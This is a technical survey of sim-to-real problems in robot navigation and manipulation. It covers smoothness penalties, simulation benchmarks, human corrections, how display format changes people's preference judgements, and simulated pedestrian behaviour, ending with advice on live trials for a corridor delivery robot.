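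Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four learning algorithms. In all 16 combinations the commands became smoother on average, though in some the change was small. The smoother policies sometimes earned less reward. On a task where the policy has to swing a pendulum upright, one algorithm's oscillation score fell from 43.9 to 5.9, but its reward fell from −153 to −173 because the smoother policy reached the goal more slowly.

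On the physical drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80 per cent and improved the smoothness score by 96 per cent compared with the earlier project's controller. It did so with a simpler reward that, without CAPS, had failed to produce a drone that was safe to fly. This is strong evidence that trembling commands waste energy. Motors that waste less energy should run cooler and probably quieter, but the researchers did not report how the drone sounded to people.

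The temporal penalty, like a jerk penalty, discourages the abrupt change needed for an emergency stop, so a separate rule has to take over to stop the robot.

Because the temporal penalty compares only successive commands, it can also be the same for steady acceleration and for chatter, which is less comfortable. Suppose the speed command goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 metres per second in one run and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 in another. Each step changes the command by 0.1 in both runs, so the penalty is the same. Penalising the second difference, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, separates them, because it is zero throughout the first run and has a size of 0.2 in the second.

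The spatial penalty also has a variant, which penalises the size of the policy's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how much each command changes with each sensor reading. For small sensor errors, the change in the command is approximately the error multiplied by the Jacobian, so this penalty reduces steepness in every direction at once, whereas CAPS tests one altered state at a time. The Jacobian takes more computation, and a network that is too flat everywhere will react weakly to real changes as well as to noise.

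### Filters, randomization and measurement

A filter smooths commands after the policy has produced them. Averaging the last two commands would remove chatter that alternates evenly between two values. But filters also delay the robot's response. If the parcel robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and its software averages the last five commands, a command to stop takes a second to take full effect, and the robot travels an extra 20 centimetres. Mysore and colleagues also found that filters, which work well with conventional controllers, behaved inconsistently with neural networks. One likely reason is that the policy was trained without the filter. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend running the same filters, control rates and safety checks in the simulator as on the robot.

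In domain randomization, engineers vary masses, friction, delay and sensor error from one simulated run to the next. A policy that has to work both with and without delay can't correct the whole error at once. In the course-keeping example, correcting a quarter of the error per step works in both cases, and the robot never swings past its heading. But without delay, this cautious policy takes 1.6 seconds to remove 90 per cent of an error that the original policy removed in 0.2 seconds. Randomization can also make a robot louder, as it did when aibo trained on bumpier ground.

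If the ranges are too narrow, they may leave out the real robot, and if they are too wide, the policy becomes needlessly cautious. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that widen the ranges as the policy improves or estimate them from real recordings.

System identification takes the opposite approach and measures the real robot so that engineers can correct the simulator. One simple check is to replay the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and see how far the two motions drift apart:

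$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2.$$

Engineers then adjust friction, delay and other values until $E$ is small. This avoids the cautious motion that randomization produces, but the values fit only one robot and go out of date as its gears wear, motors warm up and batteries age. If the simulator's equations are wrong, as when it treats a flexible arm as rigid, no choice of values will correct them. Some researchers therefore train a network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's.

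These remedies complement each other. It probably makes sense to measure what is easy to measure first, then randomise what remains uncertain, and to penalise steepness in any case. Driving more slowly also makes a robot less sensitive to most of these errors, though a slow robot can get in people's way.

### How well simulation predicts real behaviour

Engineers who compare policies in simulation need to know whether the better one will also be better on hardware. Three benchmarks from 2026 test robot arms in both settings. Most of the policies tested are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

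*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored safety separately from success. An arm could complete its task and still break a rule, for example by toppling something on the way. The study ran three policies on two tasks, picking an object out of crowded tableware and opening a drawer. Each task had an original version and a changed one, with the target recoloured or the objects moved. Each of the 12 combinations had 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

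Success rates in simulation and on the real arm had a correlation of 0.91, so simulation predicted well which combinations would succeed. The correlation for safety violation rates was only 0.09. The table gives the number of runs with a violation, first in simulation and then on the real arm.

| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
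| Tableware, changed | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Drawer, original | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

The policies broke a rule in 46 of 360 simulated runs and 123 of 360 real ones. The six drawer results alone give a correlation of about 0.02, so the six zeros for simulated tableware are not the only reason the overall correlation is low.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, and the policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ shows why. With the changed tableware, it succeeded in 18 simulated runs, all of them safe. On the real arm it succeeded in 27, but it broke a rule in 14 of those.

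A plausible explanation is that success depends mostly on the arm reaching the right place, while a violation can depend on a light knock. Whether a knocked cup falls over depends on its weight, its friction and the exact point of contact, which simulators represent poorly. But software judged the simulated runs, while a human operator judged the real ones, perhaps more strictly. Each task also had only one physical scene, which approximately matched the simulated ones. The 12 combinations are far from independent because they share only three policies. The finding is a serious warning about using simulated violation rates, but the figure of 0.09 could easily change with more policies and tasks.

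*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies on a cheap 3D-printed arm and in a simulated copy of it. None of the policies had trained on real data from that set-up. Each attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects in both settings.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
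| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

Simulation ranked the five policies correctly but overestimated their success by 9 to 31 points, a range too wide for engineers to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. Hickok advises reading simulated success as an upper limit on real success. That held for these five policies, but the changed tableware in *ManiGuard* shows that it isn't a general rule.

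Much of the difference came from the weight of a plastic bin. In one task, the arm puts objects into the bin and fails if the bin moves more than half an inch (1.3 centimetres). The real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so it slid when the arm touched it. GR00T N1.7 put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones. Weighing the bin would have been the simplest form of system identification. The real success rates also come from one room, and with 45 runs per policy they are fairly uncertain.

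In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe bad motion on real arms most directly. They ran ten policies on 18 physical tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The best policy succeeded in 12.8 per cent of attempts, while people steering the same arms by remote control always succeeded. Several policies jittered, oscillated or repeated useless movements, and some behaved unsafely. One, DM0, often moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely or intervene, whereas in a simulator such motion may lower the score by only a few points.

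Chen and colleagues' findings are limited evidence about the sim-to-real gap because their simulated and physical tasks were different, so they could not measure how any one behaviour changed between them. They also saw jitter in simulation, which they attribute to policies that predict actions without enough continuity over time. If they are right, a perfect simulator would not remove this jitter, but a smoothness penalty might. Their main results also do not report how often each policy jittered or behaved unsafely.

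All three benchmarks test arms handling objects, and none includes bystanders' reports of how the motion felt. Kim and colleagues describe contact-rich interaction as central to manipulation but typically absent from navigation. Errors in simulated contact should therefore matter less for a wheeled robot in a corridor, while delay and sensor noise should matter relatively more. The robot also has to deal with people, whom simulators represent less accurately than objects such as cups. The benchmarks support a limited practical rule of using simulation to discard weak policies and measuring smoothness and safety violations again on the physical robot.

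### Correcting the robot where it works

A person can also repair the gap without knowing which part of it caused a fault. *TRANSIC*, a 2024 method by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, is an earlier example. An arm runs a policy trained in simulation while an operator watches. When it is about to go wrong, the operator takes over by remote control and corrects the movement. A second network learns from these corrections, and the robot then executes

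$$a = a_{\text{sim}} + g\,a_{\text{corr}},$$

where $a_{\text{sim}}$ is the original policy's command and $a_{\text{corr}}$ is the learned correction. The switch $g$ is 1 when the software predicts that a person would intervene, and 0 otherwise.

With Hickok's light bin, for example, an operator might raise the robot's hand a few centimetres whenever it was about to brush the rim. The correction network would learn to add upward movement near the bin while the rest of the policy stayed the same, and nobody would need to find out that the bin's weight was wrong.

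Corrections may also supply data that ordinary demonstrations lack. Peng and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 8, 20, 32 or 40 safe demonstrations per cabinet task. In simulation, it completed the task safely in 1.0, 3.8, 1.0 and 0 per cent of runs respectively, so more demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. They suggest collecting examples of near-failures and recoveries instead. An operator who takes over just before a mistake produces such examples.

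Correction by a human operator works much better for some faults than for others. An operator can steer a robot further from somebody's feet or slow it down before a corner, but can't cancel a tremble of 15 cycles a second by hand. The operator's own sudden movements can also end up in the training data. It therefore makes sense to remove the trembling with a smoothness penalty first, then use corrections for faults in path, speed and distance. The first corrections should take place away from the public, because the operator may react too late.

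Newer methods need less of the operator's time. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several that train on simulated and real data together, including one that learns a correction to an existing policy. In Hickok's best system, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, does part of the supervising. It lets the learned policy Galaxea 0.5 grasp objects, checks the results from camera images, and can start a recovery or take over. On the real arm, this system succeeded in 29 of 45 runs, compared with 24 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of its 16 failures came from knocking the light bin, so supervision did not fully make up for the wrong weight in the simulator. The system was also slower, with a median of 197 seconds per run against 38, and the arm stood still whenever the language model was computing. Such pauses would matter more in a corridor than on a workbench, because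 the robot would block the way.

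## Why people judge a real robot differently from a simulated one

Even if the parcel robot drives down the real corridor with exactly the same path, speed and jerk as in the simulator, people who liked the trip on a screen may dislike it in the corridor, because the screen leaves out much of what they react to.

A video shows how big a robot is but not how heavy. Simulated video usually has no motor noise, and viewers can't feel the air move as a large robot passes. They also know that the robot can't hit them. Someone standing in a corridor with a real robot doesn't have that reassurance, even if the robot's safety margin makes a collision very unlikely.

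A robot also looks smaller on a screen than it does in person. The first-person videos in the interface study by de Heuvel and colleagues had a vertical field of view of 60 degrees. If such a video is 20 centimetres high and the viewer sits 60 centimetres away, it fills about 19 degrees of their vertical view. A robot 1 metre from the camera then looks about as large as a real one 3.5 metres away. Viewers can partly correct for this by comparing the robot with familiar objects, but a close pass probably still looks less alarming than it would in person.

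Raters only have to watch a recording, whereas a pedestrian who meets a robot is trying to get somewhere and has a second or two to decide whether to keep walking, slow down or step aside. A physical robot may then react to that decision, which a recording can't do. In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2019) avoided using videos for situations that normally require interaction. Their reason was a finding from developmental psychology that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but become distressed when they watch a recording.

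Context can change how people judge identical motion. In one experiment, 64 people watched the same 16-second animation of a remotely operated robot opening a fridge. Some had read that the operator was their sister, and others that it was a home appraiser they had never met. People were more comfortable with the sister, by 0.85 standard deviations, but a passer-by would not have read any such description.

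### The same trips in a headset and on a screen

De Heuvel and colleagues tested how much the display changes people's choices. Each of their 31 participants saw the same 25 pairs of simulated trips in virtual reality, in a first-person video and in a video from above, with the three formats in random order. The headset and the first-person video both placed the viewer where the simulated person stood.

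Participants liked the headset best. They felt more confident in their judgements with it than with either video, and 81 per cent ranked it first for usefulness. No format stood out as the easiest to use. Greater confidence doesn't mean their judgements were better, though, and they also found the headset more fun.

People often chose differently in different formats.

| Formats compared | Same choice | Standard deviation between participants |
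|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and top-down video | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. The study can't tell how much of the disagreement the display caused, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. Suppose that everyone has a favourite in each pair but picks it only with probability $p$, because some pairs are close and attention wanders. Two separate answers then agree with probability

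$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 69 per cent when $p$ is 0.81, even if the display has no effect at all. Some inconsistency is likely here, since the researchers had removed trips with collisions or loops and both options were usually acceptable. The two videos also agreed with each other slightly less than either did with the headset. If the headset revealed something that every screen hides, one would expect the opposite.

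De Heuvel and colleagues note that participants varied considerably. With 25 pairs each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is enough to explain the variation between virtual reality and top-down video. The variation between the two videos is larger than would be expected by chance.

When participants changed their choice between formats, they tended to pick shorter, more direct paths on the 2D screens than in virtual reality, and these paths sometimes passed closer to the person. This fits the idea that being close to a robot is less alarming on a screen. But the pattern comes from only about eight pairs of paths per participant for each comparison of formats. The researchers did not test it for statistical significance because they had not controlled how the two paths in each pair differed.

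They then trained a separate policy on the answers from each format, and another on the task reward alone. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated trips.

| Result | Virtual reality | Top-down video | First-person video | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
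| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |
| Collided | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The policy trained without any preferences kept a distance of 1.25 metres. Training on preferences collected in virtual reality added 8 centimetres, and training on preferences from top-down video removed 5, leaving a difference of 13 centimetres between the two. First-person video on an ordinary screen also led to more distance than top-down video, so the viewpoint may affect distance more than the headset does.

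Even these differences could come from training rather than from the answers. Reinforcement learning produces a somewhat different policy each time it runs, and De Heuvel and colleagues report only one policy per format. Averaging over 1,000 trips evens out differences between scenes but not between training runs. The differences in collisions are small enough to be chance. They also describe the policies trained on preferences as smoother, based on plots of four scenes, although the policy trained without preferences turned the least. Both can be true because a wide, smooth curve can involve a lot of turning.

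The study used no physical robot, and the simulated person stood still throughout. It compared only three kinds of simulation, so it doesn't show whether people's answers in virtual reality are closer to those they would give about a real robot in a corridor. It does support the researchers' advice to keep to one format when collecting preferences.

### Video and simulation against live encounters

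*Methodological Issues in HRI*, an early comparison by Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues, found surprisingly good agreement between people's responses to a physical robot and to videos. In a rented flat, a robot brought 42 people a snack from different directions. Each person took part in two of four situations, such as sitting at a table or standing against a wall. They also watched videos of an actor in the same situations, which switched to a first-person view for the final approach. Half saw the videos first.

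For people standing against a wall, the average comfort ratings out of 5 were as follows.

| Approach | Live | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the front | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| From the front left | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| From the front right | 4.19 | 4.29 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, and no difference between live and video was significant. Comfort results at the table were similar. Efficiency ratings agreed less well there, because people rated approaches from the front as more efficient on video but had no clear preference live. A smaller pilot by the same group, *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, also found moderate to high agreement, but warned against treating video as a replacement for live trials.

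The study's set-up made agreement between the live and video trials likely. The direction of a robot's approach is easy to judge from video, but its weight and noise are not. In the live trials, participants called the robot themselves, so it didn't surprise them. An operator also sat in the room, which pilot participants had said reassured them. Only 21 people took part in each situation, so the study could have missed modest differences.

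In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) randomly assigned 29 people to assemble objects with a robot arm, either in a laboratory or in a browser with a mouse. Moving objects was faster with a mouse, so the researchers used a traffic light to signal when to pick up the next part. This kept the relative speeds of person and robot similar in both settings. They reported that the two groups made consistent assembly decisions and perceived the situation similarly.

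The study provides less evidence about fear. Hümmer and colleagues point out that people know a simulated arm can't hit them, so they might keep further away from a real one. But the laboratory participants first touched the arm and moved it by hand, which gave them some reason to trust it that a stranger meeting a robot in a lobby wouldn't have. The groups also had about 15 people each, so the finding doesn't rule out differences that would matter to a designer.

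*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of comparisons between physical robots and robots on screens or in virtual reality. This meta-analysis of 34 studies found no significant difference in how human the robots seemed, how present they felt or how engaged people were. Results varied between studies, so the average may hide situations in which a physical robot matters. The researchers' answer is "it depends", according to a university news article, *Do robots need bodies* (Hindi, 2026). The meta-analysis did not examine comfort or perceived safety. It cites an earlier meta-analysis in which a robot's physical presence affected objective measures but not what people reported, which is another reason to record what people do as well as asking them.

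The clearest evidence for a difference concerns robot signals. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) asked people what a wheeled robot's signals meant, for example that it was about to turn or that its path was blocked. The robot used either coloured lights or a small humanoid mounted on top that spoke and gestured. The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who watched the robot in a Munich museum.

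The average share of correct answers was 65 per cent online and 35 per cent in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Across both settings, 77 per cent of answers correctly identified a turn when the humanoid announced it, but only 33 per cent did when a yellow light swept along the robot's side. A team that tested its indicator lights only online could therefore greatly overestimate how many pedestrians would understand them.

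Part of the drop probably comes from the viewing conditions. Online participants saw each video from a good angle and could replay it, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30. The two samples were also different people. These differences make it harder to isolate the effect of physical presence, but the museum conditions are closer to those of a pedestrian, who can't replay the robot or choose the best angle either. Most museum visitors were still spectators, though, and didn't have to avoid anything.

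These studies cover different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Video seems adequate for comparing options that are easy to see, such as an approach from the front or the side. It is less reliable when people have to notice and interpret a signal. None of the live studies tests the case that matters most for the parcel robot, in which an unprepared person has to decide how to get past it.

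### Simulated pedestrians who share the work

A simulator can also misrepresent people during training, before anyone rates the robot. Many simulators control pedestrians with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule that makes two agents share the work of avoiding each other.

At each step, the rule first works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. If the current one would, it finds the smallest change $u$ that avoids the collision, and each agent makes half of it:

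$$v_{robot}' = v_{robot} + \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad v_{person}' = v_{person} - \tfrac{1}{2}u.$$

When several agents are nearby, each pair produces a limit of this kind, and each agent takes the allowed velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

Suppose a robot and a person are 6 metres apart, moving straight towards each other at 1 m/s each, and their centres must stay at least 0.6 metres apart. The smallest sufficient change to their relative velocity is 0.2 m/s, almost all of it sideways. Each contributes 0.1 m/s, and three seconds later they pass, each having moved 30 centimetres aside. If the person is looking at a phone and doesn't respond, the robot has made only half the necessary change. It has to correct again at every later step, with less room each time.

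If simulated people always keep adjusting their paths until they are out of the robot's way, a policy can learn to drive straight at them.

Adding a few simulated people who don't yield may only teach the robot to bluff, which means driving straight at people and dodging at the last moment if they don't move. The robot may never hit anyone, but it makes people jump aside. Suppose turning aside early always adds 2 seconds, while bluffing adds 3 seconds if the person doesn't move and nothing if they do. If a fraction $q$ of people yield, bluffing adds $3(1-q)$ seconds on average, so it is faster whenever more than a third of people yield.

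To address this problem, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *HEIGHT*, made 80 per cent of their moving pedestrians ignore the robot. They wanted to keep the robot from learning to earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield, but they kept enough responsive people to resemble a real crowd. With their mixture, the robot in the example above would lose 2.4 seconds on average by bluffing, so turning aside early would be better. Van Der Meer and colleagues' pedestrians never react to the robot in training, which removes any incentive to push, but a robot trained among them may freeze in a real crowd.

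The simulated people in *HEIGHT* are unrealistic in other ways. They walk at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s, less than half of normal walking speed, to suit a slow robot, and they change velocity instantly. If one is stuck in front of a narrow passage for more than a second, the simulator gives it a new destination. A robot could therefore resolve a conflict at a doorway by blocking it until the simulated person went somewhere else. Liu and colleagues report that the trained policy worked in real corridors and busy public places, so these simplifications don't prevent a robot from getting through, but that result doesn't show whether people mind how it does so.

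### Sharing a small room with a robot

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these assumptions with people doing a physical task near a robot. At the University of Michigan and at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, pairs of participants built towers of blocks at tables around a space 3.5 metres square. A robot drove between the same tables at up to 0.3 m/s, so everyone kept crossing paths. The final data cover 80 people, who each completed and rated five trials.

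The robot used the same controller in every trial but predicted people's movements in a different way.

| Method | What it assumes about people | Significant differences in discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Nobody is there | More than with the neural network |
| Static | They stay where they are | Less than with CoHAN |
| Constant velocity | They keep their current speed and direction | Less than with CoHAN |
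| Neural network (HST) | They move like pedestrians in recordings | Less than with no prediction |
| CoHAN | They share the work of avoiding the robot | More than with static or constant velocity |

Researchers usually judge such predictions by their average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^*\rVert.$$

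Lower prediction error was not associated with significantly less discomfort. One reason is that equal errors can have very different consequences. Suppose someone is about to cross the robot's path. One prediction places them 40 centimetres behind where they will be, and another places them 40 centimetres ahead. Only the first may lead the robot to cut in front of them.

Participants moved more smoothly around the robot that ignored everyone than around any other version, and one commented that it "seemed more predictable". People and robot together also completed more work than with either of the cooperative methods, HST and CoHAN. But people were less comfortable with it than with HST. Predictability seems to help people work, but they may dislike having to do all the avoiding.

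Stratton and colleagues also estimated how much each side did to avoid collisions. On their scale, a positive number means moving out of the way and a negative one means moving towards a more direct collision.

| Place | Robot | Robot's effort to avoid people | People's effort to avoid the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Stretch, 24.5 kg | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | PR2, 226.8 kg | 0.183 | 0.024 |

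People did significantly less than the robot to avoid collisions in both places, which contradicts ORCA's assumption that both share the work equally. Those in Michigan often ignored the small Stretch and reached around it, and it sometimes got stuck near a table and blocked them. People gave way more to the heavy PR2, which has about nine times as much kinetic energy at the same speed. However, people were more uncomfortable in Michigan, with the smaller robot. The two groups also differed in age and country, and Stratton and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the robot's size from these differences.

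The participants' task may also explain why they didn't yield. They had towers to finish, while the researchers had told them the robot was only monitoring their progress. They might have yielded more readily to a robot with a more important job.

In Toulouse, people reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly. In both Toulouse and Michigan, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, and the link with discomfort did not appear in Michigan. Still, they suggest that rewarding efficient robot motion can shift the burden onto the people around the robot, and a simulation whose pedestrians don't mind moving would hide that burden.

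### Getting closer to the real corridor

Engineers can collect judgements in more realistic conditions, but each answer then takes more time and money to collect, and people have to be closer to a robot that may still behave badly.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Shows the path and speed, but the viewer does nothing | Lowest, since people can answer online | None from the robot |
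| Virtual reality | Right size and viewpoint, and possibly sound, but no danger of being hit | A headset, some space and usually a supervisor | No collisions with the robot, though some people may feel sick |
| Staged trial | Physical robot, and people who have to walk around it, but they expect it | A robot, a room, staff and few answers per hour | Low, with a speed limit and an operator ready to stop the robot |
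| Feedback during use | Real bystanders with their own errands | Little per encounter, but few people answer | Highest, because strangers meet the robot without having agreed to a test |

The difference in cost is large. De Heuvel and colleagues paid each participant €15 for 75 comparisons, or €0.20 each. Stratton and colleagues paid $20 for ratings of five trials, or $4 per rating. They also lost 8 of their 48 sessions, mostly to technical errors. Their trials averaged almost three and a half minutes. At that pace, with two people rating every trial, the 1,500 comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected would take about 85 hours of driving, not counting time to reset the room. Shorter trips would help a great deal, but live trials would still be an expensive way to train a reward model from scratch.

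Engineers could use video to reject obviously bad driving and virtual reality to train a first reward model, then learn a correction to that model from a few hundred comparisons made by people around the physical robot. They should record which format each answer came from. Otherwise the many video and virtual-reality answers will outweigh the few live ones wherever they conflict. Repeating some pairs within each format would also help engineers avoid mistaking people's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the format.

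Staged trials should give participants something to do, as the tower-building task did, because people who only stand and watch give feedback little better than that of raters at a screen. Some encounters should also happen without a countdown or spoken command. Participants can agree beforehand to meet a robot within a given hour without being told when or where.

While the robot is in use, engineers need to limit how much it experiments. A reward model learns from varied behaviour, but strangers shouldn't have to experience a frightening pass so the software can compare it with a polite one. The robot could vary its passing distance or when it turns aside, within limits that earlier participants found acceptable and that leave enough room to stop. A button like the one in Zhou and colleagues' study would let people report problems immediately. The robot's sensors could also record how often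 people swerve or stop as it approaches. Neither source includes people who take another corridor to avoid the robot, so someone should also ask those who work in the building.
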